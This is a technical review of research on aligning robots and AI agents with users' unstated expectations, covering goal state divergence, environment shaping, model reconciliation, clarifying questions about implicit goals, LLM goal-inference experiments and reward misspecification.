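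All this assumes that the user hears about the change. If someone removes the hose overnight without telling the user, the bounds become 1 and 2, and the search rejects the design.

If every change has the same cost, removing the hose counts as no worse than buying some lamp covers. The general definition allows different costs, so a designer who needs the hose for other jobs could assign a high cost to removing it. Sikes and colleagues also suggest looking at the bounds across several tasks, for instance by limiting the worst of them. This algorithm cannot consider moving the hose farther away, because that changes the cost of an action, not the starting facts.

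Sikes argues in the thesis that the search always finds the smallest acceptable set of changes if one exists, provided the planner never misses a solution. One exception is a greenhouse that already meets the limits. The search would alter it unnecessarily, because the outer loop starts at one change.

### What the experiments timed

Sikes and colleagues tested the search on problems from the International Planning Competitions of 2000 and 2002, which are standard benchmarks in planning research. They chose five small problems from each of five domains, which involve stacking blocks, moving crates, running lifts, delivering packages and flying passengers between cities. They used each original problem as the robot model and made five user models from it, each by deleting five random facts from the starting state. This gave 125 pairs of models.

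They also rewrote the goals so that all plans for a problem ended in the same state, and set both limits to 0. The program therefore only had to check whether any mismatch was possible, rather than find the largest divergence. This check is simpler, so the program could use a faster planner that does not guarantee an optimal plan.

The comparison was with a naive search that goes through the possible sets of changes one at a time. These are the average times, in seconds, for the first problem in each domain:

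| Domain | Search with planner | Naive search | One lower-bound check | One upper-bound check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 73.8 | 387.2 | 11.7 | 12.6 |
| Depot | 35.6 | 188.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Elevator | 3.7 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Logistics | 33.1 | 50.3 | 0.9 | 28.8 |
| Zenotravel | 5.1 | 23.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Across all 25 problems, the planner-based search was about four to five times as fast as the naive one, except in Logistics, where it was about one and a half times as fast. Both methods have to run the upper-bound check, which takes most of the time in Logistics (last column), so a faster search for designs saves little time there.

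The times also indicate how many designs the naive search tried. In Blocksworld, 32 lower-bound checks and one upper-bound check add up to about 387 seconds, and the same calculation fits most of the other problems. Five possible changes have 2^5 = 32 subsets, so the naive search probably had five changes to choose from and needed all five. The planner-based search seems to have made about five attempts, one for each budget. Its advantage could be larger with more possible changes, since ten changes have 1,024 subsets, but these experiments did not test that.

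Sikes and colleagues also tried a version in which the planner could mix the user's and the robot's actions in any order. They report that keeping the two plans separate gives a small improvement. But in their figures, the mixed version was faster on 20 of the 25 problems, mostly by a few per cent or less.

The thesis concludes that the method achieved perfect alignment in every domain tested, but the set-up guaranteed this result. Restoring the five facts deleted from the user's model makes it identical to the robot's, and all plans in these domains end alike, so both bounds must be 0. The robot's surroundings don't have to change, because those facts are already true there. The design that is certain to work therefore amounts to telling the user five things about the starting state. That would not be enough in the greenhouse, where a user who knew the robot's entire model could still expect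 the pail while the robot sprayed, and the bounds would stay at 0 and 4.

Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2026) say in the abstract of the AAAI version that tests on several benchmarks show that the method effectively reduces the divergence. A further test in the thesis gives more direct evidence on this than the timings do. It uses only the Elevator domain, with three random user's models per problem. This time Sikes both added and deleted starting facts, and did not guarantee that any design would remove the whole divergence. As the budget rose from one change to five, the best upper and lower bounds fell, and for one problem both reached 0. The results appear only as a plot, so it is hard to say how much each extra change helped.

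These experiments show that a laptop can search for designs within minutes in problems with 38 to 95 facts. None of them involved a person or a physical robot, so they don't show whether people would be less surprised by a robot in a redesigned room, or whether anyone can write down the user's model accurately enough to find out.

### Letting users rearrange the room

Another way to choose a change is to show the user what the robot does. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) describe a robot that pushes a box across a room by the quickest route and dirties a rug on the way. Its model does not include what boxes do to rugs, so it cannot learn to avoid the rug without a new model. The user can instead cover the rug with a protective sheet.

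Their procedure alternates between the two. The robot works out its best policy and provides some sample runs. The user, whom they call the *designer*, estimates the penalty for the side effects in those runs. If it exceeds what the user will tolerate, the user picks the change with the highest value of

penalty before − penalty after − cost of the change

and the robot plans again in the altered room. If it can no longer do its job well enough, the user undoes the change and tries another. The process ends when the penalty is tolerable, when no changes are left, or when every remaining change costs more than it saves.

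Suppose dirtying the rug has a penalty of 5, using a sheet has a penalty of 2 and rolling up the rug has a penalty of 4. Either change removes the whole penalty for dirtying the rug, so the net gain is 3 with the sheet and 1 with rolling up the rug, and the user chooses the sheet. If the sheet doesn't change the robot's route, the robot can keep the same policy, which avoids retesting a robot that already works.

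This method needs no model of the user's beliefs. Unlike goal state divergence, it can also catch a side effect missing from the robot's model, provided the user notices it in the sample runs. But sample runs show only the robot's current policy. To cover others, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein define *robust* shaping, which keeps the penalty within the user's tolerance under every policy the robot might reasonably adopt. A policy counts as reasonable if it is worse than the robot's original best policy by no more than a set amount, the *slack*.

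The slack solves the problem of the distant hose. The robot's original best plan, spraying, cost 1. With the hose moved away, watering from the pail costs 2 and spraying costs 4. A slack of 1 allows watering from the pail but not spraying, so moving the hose is enough. A slack of 3 allows spraying again. The limit works like the restriction to optimal plans, except that the designer chooses how much extra cost to allow.

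The greenhouse fire is outside the method's scope, however, because Saisubramanian and Zilberstein assume that side effects are undesirable but not safety-critical. An estimate from sample runs would be a poor safeguard against fire, since the first run in the real greenhouse might burn it down.

Sikes and colleagues object that the approach requires too much of people. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed online workers about it and analysed 180 valid responses for each of two cases. About 74% said they would put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and 92.5% would install a sensor that makes a self-driving car slow down for potholes. Of those willing to use the sheet, 64% would pay $10 for it, which is just under half of all respondents. The survey also found that 77% were willing to tolerate side effects such as a cleaning robot spraying water on the wall.

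The respondents answered a questionnaire about one simple purchase. They did not have to watch sample runs, estimate penalties or try one change after another, which is the part of the procedure that takes effort.

Sikes's method moves this work to a designer, who needs the user's model but not the user's time. That makes most sense when many people use the same kind of robot in the same kind of room. Sikes also mentions earlier research that weighed the one-time cost of a change against the repeated inefficiency of a robot doing what people expect. If a greenhouse robot waters the plants every day, the extra trips with the pail may soon outweigh the cost of a set of lamp covers.

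### Telling the user about the hose

The third remedy corrects the user's beliefs instead of changing the greenhouse. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, observed that AI systems had mostly explained their plans in terms of their own models, which doesn't help a person whose model is different. They proposed *model reconciliation*, where the system suggests changes to the person's model until the system's plan is optimal in that model too. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical study with the same main title, adds that the older explanations were more like a debugging tool for experts than like everyday explanations.

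*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* formally defines an explanation as an update to the user's model that makes the robot's optimal plan optimal in that model too. Finding one means searching through the pieces of information the robot could give. Since users don't want to hear the robot's whole model, the usual aim is to find the smallest update that works.

In the greenhouse, the user believes that watering takes two actions. The smallest update that explains why the robot sprays adds only the fact that it can water the plants with the hose in one. This makes spraying the optimal plan in the user's model, so the explanation is complete by the formal definition, even though it omits the broken lamps and the fire. A user who now expects watered plants and no other changes will find three facts different. A longer explanation that includes every effect of spraying would reduce the divergence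 to 0, but it would not prevent the fire.

The longer explanation is still useful if it comes before the robot acts, because the user can then change the request. The robot should mention the effects the user would object to, and choosing the smallest explanation is a poor way to identify them. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports a related difficulty, which is that several updates may be equally small but users value some more than others.

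Model reconciliation in this form also requires the robot's software to know the user's model. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, avoid this by waiting for a question. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. When the robot doesn't offer an action the user wants, the user can ask why, for example why it cannot grasp the greenish cup. A language model then searches the robot's records for the reason:

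- The robot has no knowledge of that kind of object.
- It knows the kind of object but has not detected one in the room.
- It has not learned the action.
- It has learned the action, but something must happen first, such as opening the microwave.

A fifth result is that the user is mistaken and the robot can do it after all. We can tell from the question which belief is wrong, so nobody needs to write down the other beliefs.

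Besch and colleagues tested the program on 40 recorded or staged situations, running each three times. When the robot had not detected an object, the program explained this correctly in every run. It explained unmet preconditions correctly in 78.79% of runs and gave correct advice on how to recover, such as where to move the wheelchair, in 78.12%. Many of the errors came from names in the robot's database, which listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas". The language model sometimes took this for an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the score for preconditions to 92.42%, but that score is based on only 11 situations. One of the researchers and the same language model that had produced the answers graded them. The researchers have not yet run a user study.

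All four reasons concern something the user wrongly thinks the robot can do. In the greenhouse, the user makes the opposite mistake and has no reason to ask about the hose until the lamps have shattered. Besch and colleagues leave mismatched goals to future work.

Their users can also correct the robot. If it refuses to put a cup in the microwave because it believes the door is shut, the user can reply that the door is open, and the program changes the robot's record to match. This helps when the camera has made a mistake, but if the user is mistaken, the correction puts a false belief into the robot model. If a greenhouse user wrongly insisted that the lamps had covers, the program would record *lamps covered* as true, and the robot would then treat spraying as harmless.

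## A cup of tea: asking about what was left unsaid

In Besch and colleagues' system, the user asks the questions. A robot can also ask the user, before it starts, which unmentioned facts matter. Even a modest kitchen has too many to ask about them all. Mechergui and Sreedharan choose the questions using a description of how the user imagines the job being done, which many users offer anyway. They call the problem *goal alignment*.

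### A ladder the robot cannot climb

A user asks a robot for a cup of tea and adds a plan: fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders, but the robot can still learn from the plan. The user probably wants the good leaves, since few people would send a robot up a ladder if any leaves would do, so the robot can look for another way to reach them.

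In this method, only the outcome has to satisfy the user, so the robot may make the tea in a way the user never pictured. Explicable planning, by contrast, tries to keep the robot's behaviour close to the user's plan. The user's plan can even describe how they would make the tea themselves. The robot's software then needs a model of what the user can do, but the rest of the method stays the same.

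### When a request is misaligned

Mechergui and Sreedharan call a goal specification *misaligned* with the true goal if the robot model allows at least one plan that achieves the specification but not the true goal. "Tea" is misaligned for a user who wants good leaves, because the robot can brew the cheap ones.

Under this definition, one bad plan is enough to make a request misaligned, even if the robot would never choose that plan. Whether a request is misaligned therefore depends on what the robot can do as much as on the request itself. People don't ask for tea made with water, and the omission is harmless while water is the only thing the robot can brew with. If the owner buys a robot that can also heat up yesterday's broth, the same request becomes misaligned. This definition gives only a yes or a no, whereas goal state divergence counts how many facts differ between two outcomes.

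### Enclosing the true goal

The robot's software first simulates the user's plan in the user's model of the robot to work out the expected state. In a small version of the case, five facts are true at the end: the tea is made, it comes from good leaves, it contains water, the ladder is at the cupboard, and the robot has used the ladder.

Call the stated goal G_H, the true goal G\* and the simulated end state S_H. Since the true goal includes the request and nothing beyond the expected state,

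G_H ⊆ G\* ⊆ S_H

Anything the user left unsaid must therefore be among the facts in S_H that are not in G_H. There are four of these facts here, so 2^4 = 16 true goals are possible.

A robot often doesn't need to know which of the sixteen candidates is right. If it can reach a state in which all five facts are true, that state satisfies every candidate, so it can start work without asking. This robot can't reach such a state, because it will never make *ladder used* true.

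"Satisfies" allows the robot's final state to contain other facts as well. For the greenhouse user who expects the pail to be left out, the simulated end state includes *watered*, *hose present* and *pail moved*. The robot can make all three true in two actions, either by fetching the pail and watering from it, or by fetching the pail and then spraying with the hose, which burns down the greenhouse.

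To fix this, Mechergui and Sreedharan add opposites such as *no fire* to the model. These are true at the end of the user's plan, so the robot has to preserve them or ask. But if every fact gets an opposite, exactly half of the facts are true in any state. The greenhouse then has seven true facts at the end and six candidates for questions instead of two. Reaching the whole simulated end state now means a goal state divergence of zero, which is a much harder target.

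### Why "is that all you want?" fails

Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that the simpler approach of asking the user whether the request is complete is bound to fail, because people leave things out for reasons other than forgetfulness. A user who cannot imagine tea without water will sincerely answer that tea is all they need.

The robot should instead name a fact and ask whether it matters, for example whether the user would mind tea made without water. In an early version of their paper on unstated goals, Tulli and colleagues similarly say that people may be unable to list everything they want in advance but can recognise it when they see it. This is plausible, and much research on learning preferences relies on it, but Mechergui and Sreedharan did not test it on people. In their experiments, a program that knows the true goal answers every question correctly.

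### Which facts explain the ladder

The robot should ask about the facts that will resolve the most uncertainty about the goal. To choose them, it must estimate how likely each fact is to be part of the true goal. This idea comes from research on plan recognition. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner (2010) inferred an agent's goal by comparing the cost of plans that reach a goal and fit the observed actions with the cost of plans that reach it but don't fit them.

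Mechergui and Sreedharan look for facts that would explain why the user's plan is as long as it is:

p(f ∈ G\*) ∝ e^(−β · |C(π_H) − C(π_f)|)

C(π_H) is the cost of the user's plan, and C(π_f) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan, in the user's model, that achieves both the stated goal and the fact f. β measures how rational the user is, as in the noisily rational model of the greenhouse user. If the two costs are close, wanting f would explain the user's effort.

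Suppose the user knows there are cheap leaves on the counter and that the robot could make tea from them in two actions, but the proposed plan takes five.

| Fact | Cheapest plan for tea plus this fact | Difference from five | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good leaves | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ladder used | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ladder at the cupboard | 4 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Made with water | 2 | 3 | 0.05 |

The formula correctly ranks the good leaves highest, but it ranks using the ladder just as high. It cannot distinguish a purpose from the means of achieving it, because both explain the five actions equally well. It also ranks water last, although every tea drinker wants it, because water is in the tea anyway and explains none of the extra effort.

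The estimate is uninformative if the user has never noticed the cheap leaves, because the five-action plan is then the shortest way to make tea that the user knows. Adding a fact to the goal can never make the shortest plan shorter, and the user's plan already achieves each of these facts, so every difference is 0 and every weight is 1. The formula therefore can't help the users who most need the method, those who leave out a wish because they see no alternative.

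### What a question is worth

The weights are only proportional to probabilities. For this example, halving them will do, which gives the good leaves and the use of the ladder a probability of 0.5 each. The value of asking about a fact f is then

V_Q(f) = p(f ∈ G\*) · V(f ∈ G\*) + (1 − p(f ∈ G\*)) · V(f ∉ G\*)

Each V is how certain the robot would be, after that answer, about whether it can satisfy the user. V is 1 when the robot would be sure either that it can or that it can't.

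An exact calculation would have to test every possible true goal. Mechergui and Sreedharan use an estimate that takes less computation, based on the set of facts that the robot cannot achieve together. If the user says yes to a fact f that the robot cannot achieve at all, the value is 1, because the robot now knows it will fail. After a yes to any other f, the value is the product of the probabilities of all the facts in that set. After a no, the product leaves out the probability of f.

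In the tea case, the set contains only *ladder used*. Asking about the ladder is worth 1 because either answer has a value of 1. A no leaves nothing in the product, and an empty product equals 1, which is correct because the robot can achieve everything else. Every other question is worth 0.5, the probability that the ladder matters, so the robot should ask about the ladder first.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the facts are independent, which is convenient but often false. For example, someone who cares whether the robot used the ladder is more likely than other people to care where the ladder ends up.

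### When to stop asking

The robot works through the questions in order of value and stops under any of three conditions:

- The user says yes to a fact that the robot cannot achieve.
- The robot can achieve each fact the user has confirmed, but not all of them together with the stated goal.
- One plan achieves the stated goal, everything the user has confirmed and everything the robot has not yet asked about.

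The robot reports that it cannot do what the user wants under the first two conditions and goes ahead under the third. The procedure always finds a satisfactory plan if one exists, because in the worst case the robot asks about every fact in the simulated end state.

The user in the tea case says that the ladder doesn't matter, and the third condition is met after one question. But the robot has not asked about *ladder at the cupboard*, so its plan must also make that true. It will carry the ladder across the kitchen, leave it there and then reach for the leaves with its arm. The method minimises the number of questions without weighing them against the effort of fulfilling wishes the user may not have. Moving the ladder is merely pointless, but the problem would matter more if making the unasked fact true used up something expensive.

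When Mechergui and Sreedharan ran their own version of the example ten times, the program needed an average of 4.2 questions, with a maximum of eight. That average is higher than the formulas suggest. If there were eight candidate facts and the order were random, the ladder question would come up after 4.5 questions on average, so the ranking may have done little to reduce the number of questions.

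They also prove the problem is at least as hard as classical planning. For any planning problem, we can imagine a user who believes the robot has a magic action that achieves the goal at once. The user's plan consists of that one action. To find out whether it can satisfy this user, the robot has to solve the original problem without any help from the user's plan.

### Sixty-nine candidates and no questions

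Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the procedure on 25 competition problems from five domains, with ten runs of each. They used each problem's original goal as the true goal and gave it to the robot with one fact missing. They made the user's model by deleting random preconditions from the actions, along with some of the effects that make facts false. They compared the procedure with a robot that asks about every candidate fact.

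| Domain | Candidate facts | Problems that needed no questions | Average questions in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 3 to 8 | 0 of 5 | 2.6 to 7.3 |
| Driverlog | 21 to 26 | 4 of 5 | 14.1 |
| Elevators | 24 to 25 | 3 of 5 | 6.7 and 14.0 |
| Logistics | 12 to 13 | 2 of 5 | 9.8 to 10.8 |
| Rover | 42 to 69 | 4 of 5 | 29.3 |

The extremes look paradoxical. One Rover problem had 69 candidate facts and needed no questions, while a Blocksworld problem with seven candidates needed 6.4.

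Two of the Rover problems had 55 candidates each, but one took no questions and the other took 29.3. The difference was whether the robot could reach the whole simulated end state. If it could, the number of candidates was irrelevant, because it satisfied all of them at once. This seems to explain their results better than their suggestion that the method works best when there are many facts.

This probably also explains Blocksworld, where a robot stacks blocks on a table. Suppose the user's model omits the fact that lifting a block takes it off the table. Simulating the user's plan in that model then leaves the block both on the table and on top of another block. No robot can achieve both, so it has to ask which one the user cares about. Most facts in Blocksworld exclude each other in this way, whereas a rover that has sent back one photograph can still send back another.

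Thirteen of the 25 problems needed no questions. In the other twelve, the robot asked about 28% to 95% of the candidates, and above 80% in all the Blocksworld and Logistics cases. So the saving comes mostly from checking whether questions are necessary, and much less from choosing their order well. When the robot asks zero questions, the guarantee covers only facts that should be true. One problem had only three candidates, so the models cannot have included an opposite for every fact.

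Computing took at most about 35 seconds per problem. A person would need longer than that to answer 29 questions about a rover, and most people would give up before finishing.

### Wishes that seemed unavoidable

The tea robot needs a complete plan from the user and an exact model of the user's beliefs. Tulli and colleagues avoid both requirements by focusing on one kind of unstated wish. In their example, a tourist wants to see the city centre on the way to the museum but doesn't say so, because every route the tourist knows goes through the centre.

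Such a place is a *bottleneck*, a state that every successful route from the start to the goal must pass through. The unstated wishes, or *implicit subgoals*, are some of the bottlenecks in the user's model. The robot's model includes the metro, so the centre is not a bottleneck in that model and the robot can bypass it.

The setting is a Markov decision process, in which actions can have uncertain results. To test whether a state is a bottleneck, the software gives a small reward for reaching the goal and a larger penalty for passing through that state. If the best policy still has a positive value at the start, the state can be avoided, so it is not a bottleneck.

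The software runs this test on a collection of models that the user might have. The collection can be infinite, because probabilities don't matter for this purpose. The software can replace an action that has three possible results with three actions that each have one certain result, without changing the bottlenecks. With a finite number of states, only finitely many of these simplified models exist. That number can still be enormous, and the experiments used at most 20 possible models.

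Each bottleneck found this way becomes a candidate for a question. The software then works out which combinations of candidates the robot can visit on its way to the goal. It does this by adding a yes-or-no marker to each state for every candidate, recording whether the robot has already been there. With *k* candidates, this multiplies the number of states by 2^k, so 64 states become 4,096 with six candidates.

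### The order of the questions

The robot stops asking when it knows that it can visit every place the user might still want, or that it cannot visit all those the user has confirmed. Until then it picks the question with the lowest expected total cost. For a candidate s, with B the set of unresolved candidates and K the confirmed ones, this is

Q((B, K), s) = C(s) + P(yes) · V(B without s, K with s) + P(no) · V(B without s, K)

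C(s) is the cost of asking about s, and V is the lowest expected cost of the questions that remain after the answer.

Solving this becomes slow with many candidates, so Tulli and colleagues prove a shortcut, which is to ask first about the places the robot cannot reach. If the answer is yes for any of them, the robot knows it will fail and can stop asking. It cannot promise success until the answer is no for all of them.

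Suppose a robot guide cannot reach the port, and can pass the castle or the market but not both. If each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, asking about the port first takes 1.75 questions on average, and asking about the castle first takes 2.25.

The shortcut depends on the preprint's assumption of these even chances. If the tourist has a 90% chance of wanting the castle, a 90% chance of wanting the market and a 10% chance of wanting the port, the robot should ask about the castle first. That takes about 2.1 questions, compared with 2.7 if it starts with the port, because the robot will usually discover the conflict between castle and market before it needs to ask about the port. A robot with good guesses about its user should therefore not apply the shortcut automatically.

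### Mazes and a ferry

Tulli and colleagues tested the method on small grids in which the robot has to find its way around obstacles. Four Rooms adds walls and doorways to the basic maze, PuddleWorld has puddles that carry a penalty, and RockWorld has valuable and dangerous rocks. This table gives the average number of questions with their method, followed by the number for a robot that asks about every bottleneck:

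| Environment | 16 squares | 36 squares | 64 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2.6 / 3.9 | 3.8 / 6.8 | 3.2 / 11.6 |
| Four Rooms | 2.0 / 3.7 | 3.2 / 3.7 | 3.2 / 3.2 |
| PuddleWorld | 3.3 / 4.8 | 4.3 / 7.7 | 3.2 / 11.6 |
| RockWorld | 2.5 / 4.8 | 4.1 / 6.9 | 3.2 / 11.6 |

The reduction in questions grows with the size of the grid, except in Four Rooms, where it disappears. These figures are averages over only three runs per configuration, and they vary a lot. The paper also reports a 0% reduction for the smallest Four Rooms grid, although going from 3.7 questions to 2.0 is a reduction of 46%. Its significance tests for the smallest grids compare running times, not numbers of questions. On the 64-square grids, the software needed more than five minutes to sort out the combinations, which is a long time for a user to wait for a question.

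They also ran an online study with 54 people. Each participant saw two robots ask questions and then watched videos of them doing the task. One robot asked about every possible location or action, and the other asked one question the method had selected. In one scenario, people wanted to visit a museum and pass the port on the way, because they believed they had to take a ferry. In the other, they wanted coffee and expected dark roast beans from a shelf, because they believed the robot couldn't get at the light roast in the fridge or pantry.

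When asked which robot they would buy, 37 of the 54 participants chose the one that asked a single question. The preference was clearer for the tour guide (20 of 28), where the thorough robot asked 22 questions, than in the office (17 of 26), where it asked five. The office result alone was not statistically significant. Perhaps more surprisingly, eight people preferred the guide that asked 22 questions. Some users may take a long list of questions as a sign of care.

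The study shows that most people like fewer questions, which is unsurprising. It did not include a robot that asks nothing, so we don't know how many would have preferred one. The researchers also assigned participants their wishes, so the study could not test whether the selected question uncovers a wish people really have.

### Giving the problem to language models

Both methods need formal models and search programs written for the purpose. A language model can read a task description and write its own questions, which would make this kind of questioning much easier to use. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested whether a language model can also work out what the user wants.

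In their example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the current account, which empties the account and triggers overdraft fees. The rent is paid, so the chatbot has met the request.

*AM-Bench* (2026), a set of 48 computer tasks for language-model agents, shows a similar pattern. Each task comes in a complete version and in six others where the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. Agents were less likely to finish when the goal was unclear. When the constraints were unclear, they mostly still finished but complied less well with the task's requirements. Someone who checks only whether the job is done will miss this kind of failure, as the bank's customer would until the fees arrive.

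Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five domains. The simulated user wanted four or five facts to be true, on average, and had told the robot about two of them. The user also held between two and four false beliefs about the starting state, which made the user's plan shorter than any plan that would work. The language models received the robot's problem, the user's version of it, the possible actions and the user's plan, and had to list everything the user wanted.

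None of the models asked a question unprompted, which Sikes and Sreedharan take as confirmation that language models rarely do. But both versions of the prompt requested the user's goals and required a final answer in a set format, and neither mentioned asking questions, so a person given the same prompt would probably have answered without asking too.

In a second experiment, the prompt told the models to write questions. Another language model, a version of DeepSeek, played the user and answered them with the true goals in front of it. The first models then received the answers and listed the goals again. This table compares matched prompts, which differ only in the added answers. It gives the share of problems in which the list was fully correct, with every wanted fact and no others:

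| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Gemma improved greatly in Blocksworld and hardly changed elsewhere. Qwen became worse in four of the five domains. With the other prompt wording, which told the models that the robot's goals were incomplete, Gemma improved in all five domains and Qwen in three. So changing a few sentences in the prompt could affect whether questions seemed to help. The percentages leave out problems that a model failed to finish, often because of the 20-minute time limit, and the excluded problems differ slightly between the two experiments.

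### Good answers, wrong lists

The questions were often sensible. For a rover problem, one model asked whether the user wanted a picture of a certain target, since the plan included calibrating the camera for it. As with the ladder, an action that the stated goal doesn't need suggests a goal the user hasn't stated. Gemma asked roughly two questions per problem, Qwen four, and Mistral, a third model, six. Mistral completed enough problems for a comparison only in Blocksworld, where its score rose from 3% to 7%.

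The simulated user was less realistic. DeepSeek often answered by listing every goal, but real users who could do that would have put the goals in the request. At other times it mixed false statements into correct answers, or replied that the user had no further goals. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the models would do with a person who only knows what matters when asked.

Even with so much help, no model reached 50% in any domain. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes the skill of deciding whether to ask from that of answering well afterwards. In its tests on conversations about financial data, further training made models much better at deciding when to ask, but answering correctly after the clarification remained the bottleneck. Qwen's results look similar, although they are partly due to DeepSeek's answers.

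Most of Qwen's decline in Rovers came from goals it added. The share of hidden facts it found fell only slightly, from 75% without questions to 70% with them, but the share of its lists with at least one goal the user didn't have rose from 5% to 34%. Across all domains, that second share rose from 11% to 36% for Qwen and from 17% to 33% for Gemma.

The models were small, with freely available weights and between 24 and 70 billion parameters, and were far from the strongest of 2026. Their scores are a poor guide to how a leading model would do on the same problems, especially when the answers contain the list the model has to write. Sikes and Sreedharan plan to test commercial models next.

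Whether an extra goal should count as a failure is also debatable. The tea robot adds goals on purpose when it carries the ladder to the cupboard, and its user still gets the right tea. But the robot takes its extra goals only from the outcome the user expected, while a language model can add one the user never imagined, such as a second payment to the landlord. A planner could catch many of these unexpected goals by simulating the user's plan and deleting any goal that isn't true at the end.

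## Two switches: when a user's reward function leads to the wrong state

The user in the tea case named a goal. Many robots are given a reward function instead, and whoever writes it has to guess what the robot will do to maximise it. Suppose one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, but the user confuses the two. If the user rewards the robot for pressing the switch they think is safe, the robot will end up in the unsafe state.

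*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, NeurIPS 2024) offers a framework for analysing such mistakes. In a preprint of the same work, *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch* (Sreedharan and Mechergui, 2024), the two researchers assume that people write a reward function because they expect it to produce certain behaviour. They therefore define a reward function as wrong if the robot's behaviour doesn't meet those expectations.

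### How often the robot is in each state

Goal state divergence looks only at the final state, but a robot can collect reward at every step and may never stop. Sreedharan and Mechergui therefore describe behaviour by *occupancy frequency*, roughly the share of its time that the robot spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. For a policy π, a state s and a discount factor γ,

x^π(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · P(the robot is in s at step t)

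where the sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factor (1 − γ) makes the frequencies of all states add up to 1. A frequency of 0 means that the robot never enters the state.

Suppose the robot presses a switch on its first step and then stays wherever the switch takes it. With γ = 0.9, the starting state has a frequency of 0.1 and the destination 0.9.

The policy's total discounted reward is the sum of each state's reward times its frequency, divided by (1 − γ). This turns the search for the best policy into a *linear program*, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The unknowns are the frequencies, and one equation per state ensures that the robot can be there only if it started there or arrived from a previous state.

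The program printed in the paper leaves out the factor (1 − γ), so its frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this example, although the text puts each between 0 and 1. The omission doesn't affect a rule like "never enter this state". But a programmer who used the printed program to require a frequency of at least 0.3 would actually require only 0.03.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses a closely related measure for beliefs about the past. It counts how many times a person who has observed an AI system believes each transition between states occurred, using the same discounting.

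### A reward that is right only in the user's model

An *expectation* consists of a set of states, a limit between 0 and 1, and a relation such as "=" or "≥" between the states' combined frequency and that limit. The user with the switches has two expectations. The frequency of the safe state should be above 0, and the frequency of the unsafe state should be 0.

Sreedharan and Mechergui don't assume that people have such numbers in their heads. They say a user would write a reward function instead of listing the expectations because a few lines of code can assign rewards to an enormous number of states, and users leave out states they think are impossible, such as the robot standing on the table.

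Their two main definitions are:

- A reward function is *human-sufficient* if every policy the user thinks the robot might choose meets all the expectations in the user's model.
- A human-sufficient reward function is *misspecified* if at least one optimal policy in the robot model breaks at least one expectation.

This definition counts only optimal policies, whereas the one for goals, in the tea case, counted every plan that reaches the goal. It also excludes a reward function with a bug in its code, unless the user's expectations still hold despite the bug. The paper explicitly leaves such errors out of its scope.

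Suppose the user gives 10 points for pressing the left switch and nothing for anything else.

| Switch | Leads to, in the user's model | Leads to, in the robot model | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Safe state | Unsafe state | 10 |
| Right | Unsafe state | Safe state | 0 |

Pressing the left switch is optimal in both models. In the user's model, it gives the safe state a frequency of 0.9 and the unsafe state 0, so the reward is human-sufficient. In the robot's model, the two frequencies are reversed, so the reward is misspecified. Moving the 10 points to the right switch would lead the robot to the safe state, but the user would reject that reward because they believe it leads to the unsafe one.

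If the user instead gives 1 point for every step in the safe state, going there is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, or 9 points in total. The best choice is then the left switch in the user's model and the right switch in the robot model. This reward leads to the safe state in both models, so the user doesn't have to find out which switch is which.

A reward function can also mix the two kinds. Let *a* be the points for pressing left minus those for pressing right, and *b* the points per step in the safe state minus those in the unsafe state. The reward suits both models exactly when 9*b* is greater than the absolute value of *a*. A user who gives 1 point per step in the safe state and adds a bonus of 10 for pressing left, meaning to help, sends the robot to the unsafe state. Such bonuses are a real risk, since Sreedharan and Mechergui cite research in which people wrote both the goal and their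 idea of how to reach it into the reward.

### Can one reward suit both models?

The paper's first theorem is that, for some pairs of models and some expectations, every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified. Sreedharan and Mechergui conclude that it no longer makes sense to talk about the user's one "true" reward function.

The two-switch case doesn't prove this, because a reward for the safe state works in both models. It would be an example only if the user could assign rewards to the switches and nothing else.

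The paper only sketches a proof of the theorem, and the appendix covers only later results. In the preprint's sketch, the user wants the robot to visit at least one of several states. Some of these states make the robot slip into a forbidden state in the user's model, and the others do so in the robot model. According to the sketch, the user therefore has to reward different states in the two models. But the user could reward all the wanted states equally and put a large penalty on the forbidden one. The robot would then avoid the slippery states in either model.

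The theorem is trivially true if the robot cannot meet the user's expectations. For example, if neither switch really leads to the safe state, every reward function is misspecified. If the robot can meet the expectations and both models are finite, a shared reward function always exists for a user with one goal state and any number of forbidden states. It rewards the goal and penalizes forbidden states so heavily that no route through them is worthwhile. If the user wants the robot to visit two places and rewards are attached only to states, a shared reward function may not exist, because a reward that draws the robot to one place can also keep it there.

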